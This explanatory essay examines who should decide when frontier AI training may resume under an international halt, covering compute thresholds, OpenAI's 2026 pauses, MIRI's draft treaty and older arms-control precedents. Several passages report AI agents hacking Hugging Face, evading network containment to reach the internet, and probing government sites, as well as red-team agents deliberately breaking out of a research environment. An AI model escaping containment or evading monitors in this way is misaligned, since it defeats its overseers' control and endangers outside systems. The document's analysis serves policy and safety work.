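# Delegating the decision to resume frontier AI training to an independent expert body

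## What would be delegated, and who decides today?

A halt on frontier AI would be an international agreement that forbids training AI systems above a set limit. Writers also call it a pause or a moratorium. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, currently the newest models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Advocates have drafted treaties for a halt, but states have not adopted one. If they did, someone would later have to decide when the forbidden training could resume. States could keep this resumption decision in a political body, a council or conference whose members vote as representatives of states, or delegate it to an expert body, a standing group whose members are chosen for scientific or technical competence and do not act on government instructions.

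### Training, compute and the limit

A modern AI model consists largely of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which are set during training. In the first phase, the developer runs vast amounts of text and other data through the model, and software adjusts the parameters after each batch to improve the model's predictions. In a later phase, called reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, often with tools such as a web browser or a place to run code, and the software strengthens behaviour that earned a reward. Running a model without changing its parameters is called inference. The difference matters here because OpenAI's pauses in 2026 mainly affected RL and inference with tools.

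All of this is arithmetic, and engineers count it in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of them roughly one addition or multiplication. For a standard language model in which every parameter takes part in every step, a rule of thumb gives the total for the first phase:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with one trillion parameters and ten trillion tokens of data would need about 6 × 10¹² × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A leading AI chip of 2023 performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, so 20,000 such chips would take just under three months to train it.

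A training-compute threshold is a limit on this total. The European Union's AI Act already has one, and presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk. The developer may still go ahead, but takes on extra duties such as testing and incident reporting. Under a halt, a similar threshold would prohibit anyone from training with more compute than the limit. Developers could still use existing models and train smaller ones, unless the treaty forbade that too.

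Compute suits this purpose because a developer can estimate it before a run starts, and because a run of that size needs a data centre full of specialised chips, which is hard to hide. But compute tracks capability only loosely. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer operations, so a fixed threshold would allow increasingly capable systems. Whoever managed the limit might have to lower it during the halt as well as raise it at the end.

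### Lifting a halt is a separate decision

Governments could agree on a halt without agreeing on what they fear. One might worry about cyberattacks, another about losing control of the systems, and a third about falling behind a rival. To lift the halt, somebody has to conclude that something has changed, for example that new safety methods work or that the original fear was mistaken. That conclusion needs different evidence than the decision to halt did, and different governments may have to reach it years later.

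A halt also changes the default from allowing training to forbidding it, so a body with the sole power to permit training can prolong the halt by doing nothing. The body could permit some training, by raising the threshold tenfold or allowing one named run under inspection, and wait to see what happens. Resuming too early would be harder to repair than halting for too long. States can end an overlong halt the day they notice it, although they will have lost the benefits of training in the meantime. But people can copy or steal a trained model's parameters, and a second halt would not recover the copies.

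How much power a state gives up depends on whether the expert body's authority is advisory or binding. Suppose a town closes a cracked bridge and hires an engineer to judge when it is fit for traffic. If the town council votes on reopening and can ignore the engineer's report, the engineer has advisory authority. If the bridge reopens on the engineer's signature, without a vote, the engineer has binding authority. The inspection may be identical in both cases, but they differ in whether the council can overrule the engineer and whom the town will blame if the bridge falls.

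### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

No halt is in force, so the companies that train frontier models decide for themselves when to stop and resume. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, stopped and resumed twice in 2026.

The first pause followed an incident in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes the pause. The company suspended inference in its research clusters for frontier runs that could execute code or use internet-connected tools, and staff then reviewed each workload to decide which could safely resume. It also paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and its largest planned RL run was still on hold at publication. OpenAI cited both the hack and early evidence that an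 upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities in the Preparedness Framework, the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities.

That framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at the Critical level, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), which described the episode as the first time the company had paused aspects of development over safety. OpenAI applied a rule agreed in advance and bore what it called great cost and delays, but it also wrote the rule, made the finding and carried out the consequence itself. The government was only notified. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plans to delay Astra's release.

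The September pause is the clearer case, because OpenAI published its reasons for stopping, its conditions for restarting and, eventually, its restart date. On 20 September, an AI agent in a training run got around network restrictions meant to keep it off the live internet. Some press copies give the date as 2 September, but OpenAI's incident report, quoted at length in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), gives 20 September. Only that date fits OpenAI's later count of eleven days up to the restart on 1 October.

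The reason OpenAI gave was that its safety case had failed. A safety case is a structured argument that an activity is safe enough under stated assumptions, and this one assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. The incident exposed a gap in the network controls. OpenAI stopped the affected run, decided never to resume training that model, and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models. Before ending the pause, it required confirmation that the gap was closed and further red-teaming, in which people or programs attack a system to find its weak points.

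OpenAI had trouble even with the first step, stopping one run. In August it had said that, for the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they cannot rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. On 20 September the run failed to stop automatically, and staff were unsure whether it should have stopped. Someone stopped it manually about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert. If the alert was one of the most serious, OpenAI exceeded its own limit by about two hours.

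The wider pause was also shorter than the eleven-day figure suggests. According to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), an Associated Press report, OpenAI decided to halt development within hours of its disclosure, on Friday 25 September, of other incidents over the summer. On that timing, the eleven days are counted from the incident, and the wider pause lasted about six. OpenAI told the press it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", a looser condition than the two in its incident report.

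OpenAI restarted RL training and internal inference of its frontier models on 1 October and announced this on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company had set teams of its own AI agents to break out of the research environment. The agents found previously unknown flaws, and some reached the live internet. OpenAI then patched the software and tightened its restrictions. It concluded that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This is weaker than finding that no route exists, but OpenAI evidently judged it sufficient.

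OpenAI also now trains frontier models without live internet access, and will continue to until better safeguards justify more access. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company did not share what those improvements would look like. So OpenAI has kept another resumption decision for itself, this time without a published test.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes the company's general procedure. A model needs a safety review to advance from one stage of development to the next. The company's determinations "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Because both steps are worded as possibilities, it is unclear whether either group examined the restart of 1 October. In another statement, OpenAI promised to slow or stop development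 whenever "we find" that going ahead would pose an unacceptable risk, which also leaves the judgment to the company.

Outsiders could check little of this. One of the flaws the agents found was in Brotli, a widely used compression tool. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that updated versions of Brotli and a public record of the flaw have since been published. Anyone with the skill can inspect that repair, but it does not show whether the training environment as a whole was secure on 1 October, or what evidence persuaded OpenAI that it was. Two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year but had not verified OpenAI's fixes for them. The public did not learn that training had restarted until three weeks later.

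OpenAI deserves some credit for stopping work it wanted to do and publishing embarrassing details. But its pause bound nobody else, and before restarting it had to answer only the fairly narrow question of whether it had fixed its containment well enough to continue. A body in charge of an international halt would have to decide the much larger question of whether anyone should train systems more capable than those that exist, and its answer would have to be one that rival governments could accept.

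### Where governments stood in late November 2026

Condon notes that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had both called for a slowdown by late September. President Trump answered that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". In the same month, six leading companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary White House accord on safety measures, which has no formal enforcement mechanism.

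After Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington, the White House announced late on 25 September that the US and China would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which Trump prefers to call "super intelligence", and would set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. China's foreign ministry described the outcome in similar terms. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, observed that nobody had made clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The agreement commits both governments to hold another exchange by November and to create the channel, but it doesn't limit what either country may train.

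Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said earlier in November that he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. He described an expectation with no commitment behind it, and it concerned the release of models. A halt to training would apply earlier, before the model exists. In the same article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, judged an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

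Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Rediff (2026) gives each side's account. Bessent told CNBC the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported a broader remark by Xi that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. The understanding Bessent described is about military use of AI. Xi's remark is closer to the concerns behind a halt, but it is a statement of purpose, and a government could accept it and still train whatever it liked. Bessent also said the US would restrict the sale of advanced AI chips to China. This would affect how much compute China can gather, but it is a measure by one rival against the other.

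The proposal closest to an expert body came from scientists. On 13 October, CNA reports, about 400 of them from 34 countries published an open letter calling for an international body for advanced AI systems with cyber capabilities. The signatories, who include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, argued that companies' voluntary commitments are not enough, and that frontier models should be subject to independent oversight and should at first have no connection to outside networks. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign, and has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures. A few days before the letter appeared, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI.

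The letter doesn't commit any government or company to anything. The body it proposes would set containment standards for the whole industry and keep a registry of serious security incidents, which the signatories eventually want made public. It would have no say over when training may start. Its powers would have been useful in September, when OpenAI assessed its own containment against its own standard.

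## What forms could the delegation take, and which do the draft treaties choose?

States could give an expert body anything from a right to comment to the final decision. Suppose that a halt forbids training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and Canada asks the other states to raise the limit to 10²⁵ because a Canadian laboratory claims to have found a reliable way to keep advanced systems under human control. The expert body studies the results and finds them convincing. Whether the limit then rises depends on which of five main forms the delegation takes, described here from weakest to strongest.

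### One request under five rules

A body with advisory authority sends the council of states a report in favour of the increase. The council can adopt the report, reject it or leave it off the agenda, and if it does nothing, the limit stays at 10²⁴. A state with enough influence over the agenda can therefore block Canada without a vote. The experts can't block the council's decision, so the council could have raised the limit even if they had found the laboratory's claim worthless.

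The treaty could instead have the experts draft the change and the states approve it. The states still decide, as they would if the experts only gave advice. But if the council may vote only on changes that the experts have proposed, the experts can also block the increase by not proposing it. Canada then needs the consent of both the experts and the council, and inaction by either keeps the halt in place. The voting rule matters too, because Canada could win a simple majority vote against the US and China, but either of them could stop the increase if the council decides by consensus.

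A presumptive recommendation takes effect unless the council votes it down. Once the experts side with Canada, its opponents have to collect the votes to block the recommendation. If the council never meets or fails to agree, the limit rises.

The International Seabed Authority, through which states govern mining on the deep ocean floor beyond national jurisdiction, already has a rule of this kind. A company or state that wants to explore or mine a site submits a plan of work, which the Authority's Legal and Technical Commission, a body of specialists, reviews. Under a 1994 agreement that modified the original treaty, the Authority's Council of member states can reject a plan that the Commission recommends for approval only with two-thirds of the votes cast, including a majority in each of the Council's voting groups. If the Council does not decide within a set period, normally 60 days, the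 plan counts as approved.

The seabed rule lets the Commission help an applicant whom the Council is reluctant to approve, but not stop one whom the Council favours. The Council may still approve a plan when the Commission recommends against it or makes no recommendation. Under the same rule, Canada could win with little more than a third of the votes. The council could also raise the limit against the experts' advice, which drafters who fear a premature resumption would presumably want to prevent.

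Under a certification trigger, states agree in the treaty on the condition for raising the limit. For example, the limit might rise to 10²⁵ once the expert body certifies that a system has withstood a fixed number of hours of attack by paid testers without producing harmful output. The limit then rises without a vote, much as the 2015 Iran nuclear deal tied the lifting of sanctions to inspectors' findings. A state that has changed its mind would have to get the treaty amended or leave it. The experts can block the increase by withholding the certificate, and if they do nothing, the halt continues. But they are supposed to judge only whether the system passed, so they can't withhold the certificate on the grounds that the world is unready.

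The weak point of a trigger is its test. In one trial, testers spent about 3,000 hours in total on a safeguarded model, and none got harmful answers in all ten test cases, though they succeeded in many. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people beat all ten cases within five days. If a treaty had made the first result its trigger, the experts would have reported the test result correctly but certified a system whose safeguards could be beaten in every case.

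With full binding discretion, the body receives a general mandate, such as permitting training when the risk is acceptable. It then decides what counts as acceptable, much as an independent central bank chooses an interest rate. It could grant Canada's request, allow half the increase, or refuse until governments have a plan for mass unemployment. States could overrule it only by amending the treaty, replacing the body's members, or withdrawing. If the body does nothing, the halt continues and no ordinary vote can end it.

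A form's strength is a poor guide to how long a halt would last, because a powerful body may be more cautious than the states and use its power to prolong the halt. What happens when nobody acts matters just as much. Of the five forms, only the presumptive recommendation treats the states' silence as permission, and only after the experts have acted. A treaty can also treat the experts' silence as permission, as one draft does for smaller training runs.

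### The MIRI agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation that wants to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) until someone can do so safely, has written the most detailed of the drafts discussed here. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition, led by the US and China, that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². For comparison, they estimate that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, used 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

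Article III sets up an Executive Council and a Coalition Technical Body. The Council starts with two members, the US and China, and can expand. The technical body, under a Director-General, coordinates the monitoring and proposes changes to technical definitions, including the compute thresholds. Decisions the Council takes on its own initiative need consensus, and any member can veto the technical body's decisions.

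The technical body is only partly independent of governments. The Council appoints and can recall the Director-General, who serves a four-year term, renewable once. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, representatives of the signatory states staff the division that decides which AI research to restrict. If Washington and Beijing could not agree on a Director-General, it is hard to see who would propose a change to the limit.

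Canada would have no seat on the Council at first. It could try to persuade the technical body, or recommend an amendment that the Council could ignore. If the technical body decided in Canada's favour, the next step would be unclear, because the articles differ. Under Article III the technical body "proposes" changes, which suggests that the Council must approve them. Under Article XIV the body may make such changes itself, and they stand unless the Council vetoes them. The commentary on Article XIV supports the first reading, since it describes the consensus requirement as a safeguard against pressure to relax thresholds. MIRI's summary supports the second, since it describes a technical body that updates thresholds as needed and Council members who can veto its decisions.

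On both readings, one government can stop the increase by saying no. The readings differ when a government doesn't respond, perhaps because an election or a trade dispute has made any answer awkward. The halt then continues if the change needs approval, but ends if the change only has to avoid a veto. A president who would never sign a permission might be willing to let one pass. Negotiators would need to settle in the text which rule applies. Even on the second reading, the technical body would be much weaker than the seabed commission, because either of the two members could block its recommendation, while rejecting the commission's takes two-thirds of the voting members.

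The Director-General also has an emergency power. If inaction would pose a security risk, he or she can change a threshold immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it by consensus. This power is most obviously useful for tightening a limit, for example when a new algorithm makes training at 10²⁴ FLOP dangerous. But either government can then bring back the old, looser limit by withholding approval. The consensus rule therefore makes an outdated limit hard to lower, though it also guards against a hasty increase.

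Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, after about two years an unchanged limit would allow capabilities that had once taken ten times as much compute, which is as large an increase as Canada asked for. To prevent this, the agreement would restrict research on better algorithms, and the technical body would test models trained within the limits to see whether the thresholds still made sense. Scher and colleagues concede that some algorithmic progress may continue despite the bans, which would loosen the halt without anyone having decided to do so.

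Article III does not limit the emergency power to tightening restrictions. If a secret project outside the coalition seemed close to superintelligence, a Director-General might argue that the security risk now lay in holding back the coalition's own developers. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk from a covert project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. Thirty days would also be long enough for a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, which would take about two weeks on the 20,000 chips in the previous section's example. The developer would still have the trained model after the permission lapsed. The main safeguard is that inspectors from both governments must approve any such run in writing before it starts.

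Raising the limit alone would not restore the freedom to train, because runs above 10²² FLOP may use only techniques on a whitelist that the technical body maintains. If the Canadian laboratory's control method was new, the body would also have to add it to the list. The research restrictions would remain until someone changed them. Under this agreement, resuming training would therefore take several decisions, which could come months or years apart.

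### More power over one run than over the halt

Article IV gives the technical body more power over individual runs. If monitoring reveals worrying capabilities or behaviour, the body can order the developer to pause a run, or a class of runs, until it judges them safe to continue. A state that discovers an illegally large run must stop it, and the run can restart only with the body's approval. In September, OpenAI made both kinds of decision itself.

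The difference makes sense because a mistaken pause delays one developer by some weeks, whereas a mistaken increase in the limit lets every developer in the coalition train above the old one. A dangerous run may also need to be stopped within hours, before governments can confer. Scher and colleagues list speed as one benefit of their structure, but they also let the US or China veto the body's decisions, and the veto has no exception for single runs. The US could apparently cancel an order that stopped an American company's run, and China could block that run from restarting after the technical body had cleared it.

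One clause gives the technical body more influence over resumption than its role in setting thresholds does. The body may authorise exceptions for medical uses, driverless cars, tests of a model's safety and anything else that the Director-General considers safe. The last category is open-ended, and exceptions may cover supervised runs above the prohibited level, so Canada could ask for permission to carry out one named run without changing the general limit. The wording is also clearer than for thresholds. The technical body authorises the exception, which stands unless a Council member vetoes it, so this is a presumptive form with a very easy veto. A series of such exceptions could loosen the halt considerably before anyone formally proposed to end it.

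A state that gave up on the Council could withdraw, but it would not regain the right to train. The agreement has no end date, and a party that leaves must give twelve months' notice, during which it must hand over its large clusters of AI chips or make them permanently inoperable. After leaving, it would still face possible sabotage or military action if it tried to build superintelligence. Many arms control treaties let a state do as it likes once it has left, but a government that wanted to resume training lawfully under this one would need the Council's consent.

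Scher and colleagues describe circumstances in which the coalition might lift the restrictions. These might include a strong research field in alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), with a years-long record of success and a consensus that its methods would work for superintelligence. They might also include strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a globally monitored project to develop AI with due caution. Leaders might add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power. The explanatory text lists these as possibilities, but Articles III and XIV, which govern changes to the limits and to the agreement, don't make any of them a trigger. A conference of all parties would review the agreement every three years, but only the Council could amend it.

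### The earlier draft gave the experts more

An earlier version is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for an international ban on superintelligence. Its Article III creates an International Superintelligence Agency with a fifteen-member council, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten members elected by the parties for two-year terms. When the agency's Technical Secretariat proposes a change, the council has 24 hours to reach consensus. If it fails, a simple majority of those present and voting can pass the change.

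The article does not mention a veto. Ten members make a quorum, so if exactly ten attended and all voted, six could raise the limit to 10²⁵ FLOP even if the US and China both opposed it. States would still have to approve the increase, and the limit would stay where it was if the council never voted. But the Secretariat would need only a majority of the votes cast on a council of fifteen governments. A majority could also keep an emergency reduction in force after thirty days, whereas under the later agreement either the US or China could prevent this.

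The agency has more power of its own over smaller runs. Under *Article IV* on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* site, states report any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP in advance, and a run counts as approved if the agency does not respond within 30 days. The agency can extend its review as often as it likes, although states may appeal against excessive delay. It can also order a pause and decide when the run may continue, and the article mentions no veto over that decision. The agency therefore comes close to full binding discretion within this range, but it would need approval from two-thirds of the council to grant an exception above 10²⁴ FLOP.

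MIRI deliberately moved away from this centralised agency. The later agreement creates a body that helps states coordinate and leaves most verification to the main powers. It also reverses the rule on silence, because a monitored run can't start until American and Chinese inspectors both approve it. Scher and colleagues explain that decision-making power should reflect geopolitical realities, since no agreement would work without the US and China.

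The drafters believe that superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone, so they had strong reason to protect the halt from short-sighted politicians. Their draft still gives two governments control over nearly everything the technical body does, presumably because they judged that neither government would give up the sovereignty a stronger body would require. If so, the draft is evidence of what its own supporters think states would sign.

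### Does the MIRI agreement have an exit plan?

Some supporters of a rival approach called controlled takeoff complain that the MIRI agreement has no exit plan. They want developers to keep building more capable systems under international supervision, for as long as they can control them, and to use those systems for safety research. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) summarises one version, the AI Futures Project's Plan A, in which the US and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040.

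Defenders of MIRI's approach reply that its agreement sets up a body that can change the rules. Once developers produce credible safety cases, that body can judge them, and it will know far more than anyone drafting criteria today. The defenders also doubt that Plan A is any more specific about the end. Critics answer that if the body begins approving new development, the world is more or less back in Plan A. Their deeper objection is that the agreement would slow the research needed to produce a safety case. It would restrict large training runs and much research on AI methods, which could deprive scientists of the capable systems they want to study and work with. The halt might then last a long time because researchers couldn't gather the evidence needed to end it.

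The exceptions clause, which covers safety evaluations, partly addresses this. A research team that needed a larger model for an experiment could petition the technical body, and an independent panel could check whether the need was real. But the two camps disagree about how much such experiments would achieve. Advocates of controlled takeoff expect to get useful safety research out of AI systems they don't fully trust. Their opponents think any system capable of the hardest parts of that research would already be too dangerous to use.

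The agreement does have a procedure for change, as its defenders say, and it would be foolish to fix every criterion now. But if the US and China interpreted the same safety case differently, they would have no standard that both had accepted in advance. No third party could break the tie, because disputes go to the Council, on which both countries sit. The halt would then stay in place indefinitely, which may be what the agreement's drafters prefer.

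Plan A's date avoids this deadlock, but 2040 could arrive before anyone has solved the safety problem. It could also be too late. *Agreements Have a Clock* points out that computing power keeps growing even during a pause that everyone obeys, so the later a state cheats, the less time it needs to reach the frozen frontier. Supporters of Plan A also worry about very long halts, because agreements of this sort often broke down in the war games they ran.

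Another proposal relies on hardware. In a 2026 op-ed in Mint, an Indian newspaper, three professors at the University of California, Berkeley, described a "hardwired pause", in which manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips that can only run approved models. States would phase out the older chips as the new ones arrived. The professors, who belong to a larger group that studied the idea, think such a pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient. They leave the decision to pause to policymakers and don't say who would decide to end it.

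The proposal would still involve some delegation. It includes internationally governed "scientific preserves" where researchers could use training-capable chips for declared and transparent work. Someone would have to decide which projects to admit, which resembles the MIRI technical body's power to grant exceptions. Once the old chips were gone, Canada would also have to wait for factories to make new ones, even if it won its higher limit. The delay would be a drawback if the decision to raise the limit was right, but if it was wrong, states would have time to reverse it before anyone trained a dangerous model. None of the other drafts has this delay.

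### What older treaties offer

Treaty drafters usually borrow from earlier agreements, but these offer little precedent for deciding when to resume training. A 2026 survey of exit terms covered the main agreements that resemble a halt, including nuclear arms treaties, the biological weapons ban, the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, the Paris Agreement on climate and the ozone treaties. Their restrictions end on a set date or when a state withdraws, and none of the exit clauses the survey describes depends on a finding that the danger has passed.

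The START treaty of 1991, which cut American and Soviet nuclear forces, ran for fifteen years and could be extended. Either side could leave on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. Several other treaties contain the same clause, and each state judges for itself whether events qualify. The US used it in 2002 to leave the treaty limiting missile defences, and North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, although many parties don't recognise that withdrawal. The naval treaty required no reason. After a minimum term, any signatory could end it for everyone by giving two years' notice, as Japan did.

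The ozone treaties come closest to making later action depend on research. When states adopted the Vienna Convention in 1985, they were unsure what limits they needed and committed mainly to research. Binding limits followed two years later in the Montreal Protocol. The survey proposes the reverse order for AI, with states restricting training first and working out during the halt what would justify relaxing the restrictions.

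It grades the ways of ending a halt on four standards: accuracy (how well a condition tracks whether resuming is safe), verifiability (whether states can check that the condition holds), preservation of sovereignty (how much control states keep), and precedent (whether earlier treaties have used something similar). The grades are qualitative judgments.

| Way of ending the halt | Accuracy | Verifiability | Preservation of sovereignty | Precedent |
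|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition for relaxing it | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| Absence of AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Leaving the conditions to a later decision | Not applicable | Not applicable | High | Medium |

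Progress in preparedness is the only condition for resuming training that the survey scores high on accuracy. The more familiar conditions score badly. A date, for example, is easy to check but doesn't track the danger. Preparedness could be tested in several ways. A laboratory might have to build a capable system that withstands attack by well-paid testers, or one whose outputs researchers can fully explain from its internal workings. Each government might also have to submit a plan for dealing with job losses and international disruption. The survey doesn't recommend any particular test, or claim that one alone would make AI development safe.

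The other two new ideas share a weakness, since each gives somebody a way to prevent resumption. If the halt ends after a period without AI incidents, a group that wants it to continue can cause one. If it ends when states create a joint AI project, and the treaty requires a particular country to take part, that country can keep the halt in force by staying out. Also, a few years without incidents involving today's systems would not show that more capable ones were safe.

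The recommendation is to set the conditions for relaxing the agreement later, by a deadline. The agreement would last five years, during which states would set up a new organisation to propose the conditions. These would have to address AI systems beyond human control, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society, and the states would have to agree to them. If the states could not agree after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A state could also withdraw on four months' notice after extraordinary events, chiefly because a country outside the agreement might develop frontier AI.

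This option combines two of the five forms. The organisation first proposes conditions to the states. If they approve, it then determines whether anyone has met them, which looks like a certification trigger. For Canada, this would mean one political argument over the general test, then a technical ruling on its laboratory's results. Requiring the states' consent is meant to stop the organisation from setting conditions that are too lax or too strict, since governments may differ widely about the risk. This requirement also explains why the option scores high on sovereignty. The survey doesn't grade it for accuracy or verifiability, because both would depend on the conditions the organisation proposed and the states accepted.

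Deadlock would end the halt under this treaty, since one government can refuse to accept any conditions and then decline to extend, whereas in MIRI's agreement one government can keep the halt going by refusing to approve a change. This way out may make the treaty easier to sign, because no state risks being locked in forever. But it rewards whichever government is keenest to resume, and if that government turns out to be wrong about the danger, nobody can recall the models trained in the meantime. Scher and colleagues also warn that a pause of about five years might not be long enough.

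The survey suggests that if full agreement looked too unlikely, the treaty could name a smaller group of states whose consent would be enough. That would stop a minor signatory from blocking agreement. It would do little to stop the US or China from doing so, since neither would be likely to join a treaty that left it out of the group.

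## Is "safe to resume" a technical or a political judgment?

Most drafts for a halt leave someone to decide whether training is safe enough to resume. That judgment is only partly technical, because it depends on at least five questions and evidence can settle only some of them. The table applies all five to Canada's request to raise the limit from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Question | In Canada's case | What evidence can do |
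|---|---|---|
| What can the system do? | Could a model of this size carry out serious cyberattacks or evade its developers' control? | Settle much of it, once there is a model to test |
| How likely is harm? | What is the chance that the laboratory's control method fails disastrously? | Narrow the range |
| How much risk is acceptable? | Is a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe too high? | Inform the answer, but not supply it |
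| Who bears the risk? | Would countries without AI companies suffer too if the method failed? | Show who is exposed, but not whether that is fair |
| Who gains from resuming? | Would the benefits reach anyone outside Canada? | Estimate the gains, but not whether they justify the risk to others |

Even the capability question, the most technical of the five, involves guesswork during a halt. The model Canada wants to train does not exist yet, so the experts would have to extrapolate from smaller models.

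### Same probabilities, opposite policies

An invented example shows how far agreement on the facts can take two governments. Suppose everyone accepts that one more year of the halt would cut the chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points and cost $1 trillion in lost growth. The extra year is worth its cost if

Δp × L > C

where Δp is the reduction in the probability of catastrophe, L the loss a catastrophe would cause and C the cost of waiting. The break-even loss is C divided by Δp, or $1 trillion ÷ 0.001, which is $1,000 trillion.

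One state values the loss at $500 trillion, so the extra year prevents an expected loss of $0.5 trillion. That is half of what the year costs, and the state votes to resume. Another state values the loss at $5,000 trillion, so the same year prevents an expected loss of $5 trillion, and it votes to wait. Perhaps the first state counts only the people alive today while the second also counts the generations that would never be born, and no experiment could show which is right.

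An expert panel could still settle their dispute by showing that waiting the year would cut the risk by less than 0.02 points, in which case both states would resume, or by more than 0.2 points, in which case both would wait. Their values decide the matter only between those two figures. AI researchers, however, are far from agreeing on such a number.

The two states might also agree on the value of the loss and still vote differently, because waiting costs one more than the other. Suppose each would lose $100 trillion in a catastrophe, so that waiting the year is worth $100 billion to each. If one is home to the leading AI companies and bears $900 billion of the cost, it will want to resume, while the other, which has no such companies and bears $10 billion, will want to wait.

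Real proposals contain such judgments. Scher and colleagues, who drafted the MIRI agreement, write that a 10% chance of extinction is "unacceptable". They take the 10% forecast from surveys of expert opinion, but calling that risk unacceptable is their own value judgment. They defend it by pointing out that industries such as nuclear power take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. This is a good argument for consistency, and most people would probably accept it at 10%. It would be less decisive at 0.1%, where a government might give more weight to the downsides they concede, including lost benefits from AI, losses in financial markets and the end of the American lead.

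### Questions that science can pose but not answer

In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the American nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg used the term "trans-scientific" for questions of fact that people can state in scientific terms but that science cannot answer. One example was the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident, for which he used a figure of one in ten million per reactor per year. Checking this by observation would require running 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years, and even then we should expect only about one accident. Engineers instead calculate the chance from the failure rates of individual parts. Weinberg distrusted these calculations, partly because nobody can prove that they include every way a reactor might fail.

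His other main example was low-level radiation. Regulators allowed a yearly dose that might raise the mutation rate in mice by half a percent. An experiment to detect this effect with 95% confidence would need about eight billion mice.

The probability of an AI catastrophe is harder to estimate than that of a reactor accident. Nobody can introduce superintelligence many times and measure how often catastrophe follows. Engineers also can't add up the failure rates of a model's parts because, as Scher and colleagues note, the inner workings of current models are largely opaque even to their developers.

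Some of this ignorance may be temporary. *Science and Trans-Science*, a letter to the journal that had published Weinberg's article of the same name, criticized him for mixing questions that science can never answer with questions that it cannot answer yet. A halt gives researchers time to work on the second kind. If they learned to explain a model's outputs from its internal workings, for instance, science could answer some of the disputed questions about risk.

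Engineers can also make an unanswerable question matter less. Weinberg describes how the dispute over radiation from nuclear plants eased once manufacturers could build reactors that emitted a hundredth of the permitted dose or less, even though scientists still didn't know the exact effect of the permitted dose. A control method with a similarly large safety margin might satisfy both states in the invented example without either changing its values.

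Weinberg distinguished the decision to go ahead with a technology from the scientific questions behind it. In the case of a planned American supersonic airliner, he thought scientists could settle whether more sunlight causes skin cancer, and could partly settle whether the aircraft's exhaust would damage the ozone layer. But whether to build it was a choice about values, and he thought such a choice had to be political where people disagreed about those values. He wanted scientists to say openly where their knowledge ended, and observed that those with a position to defend often found this hard.

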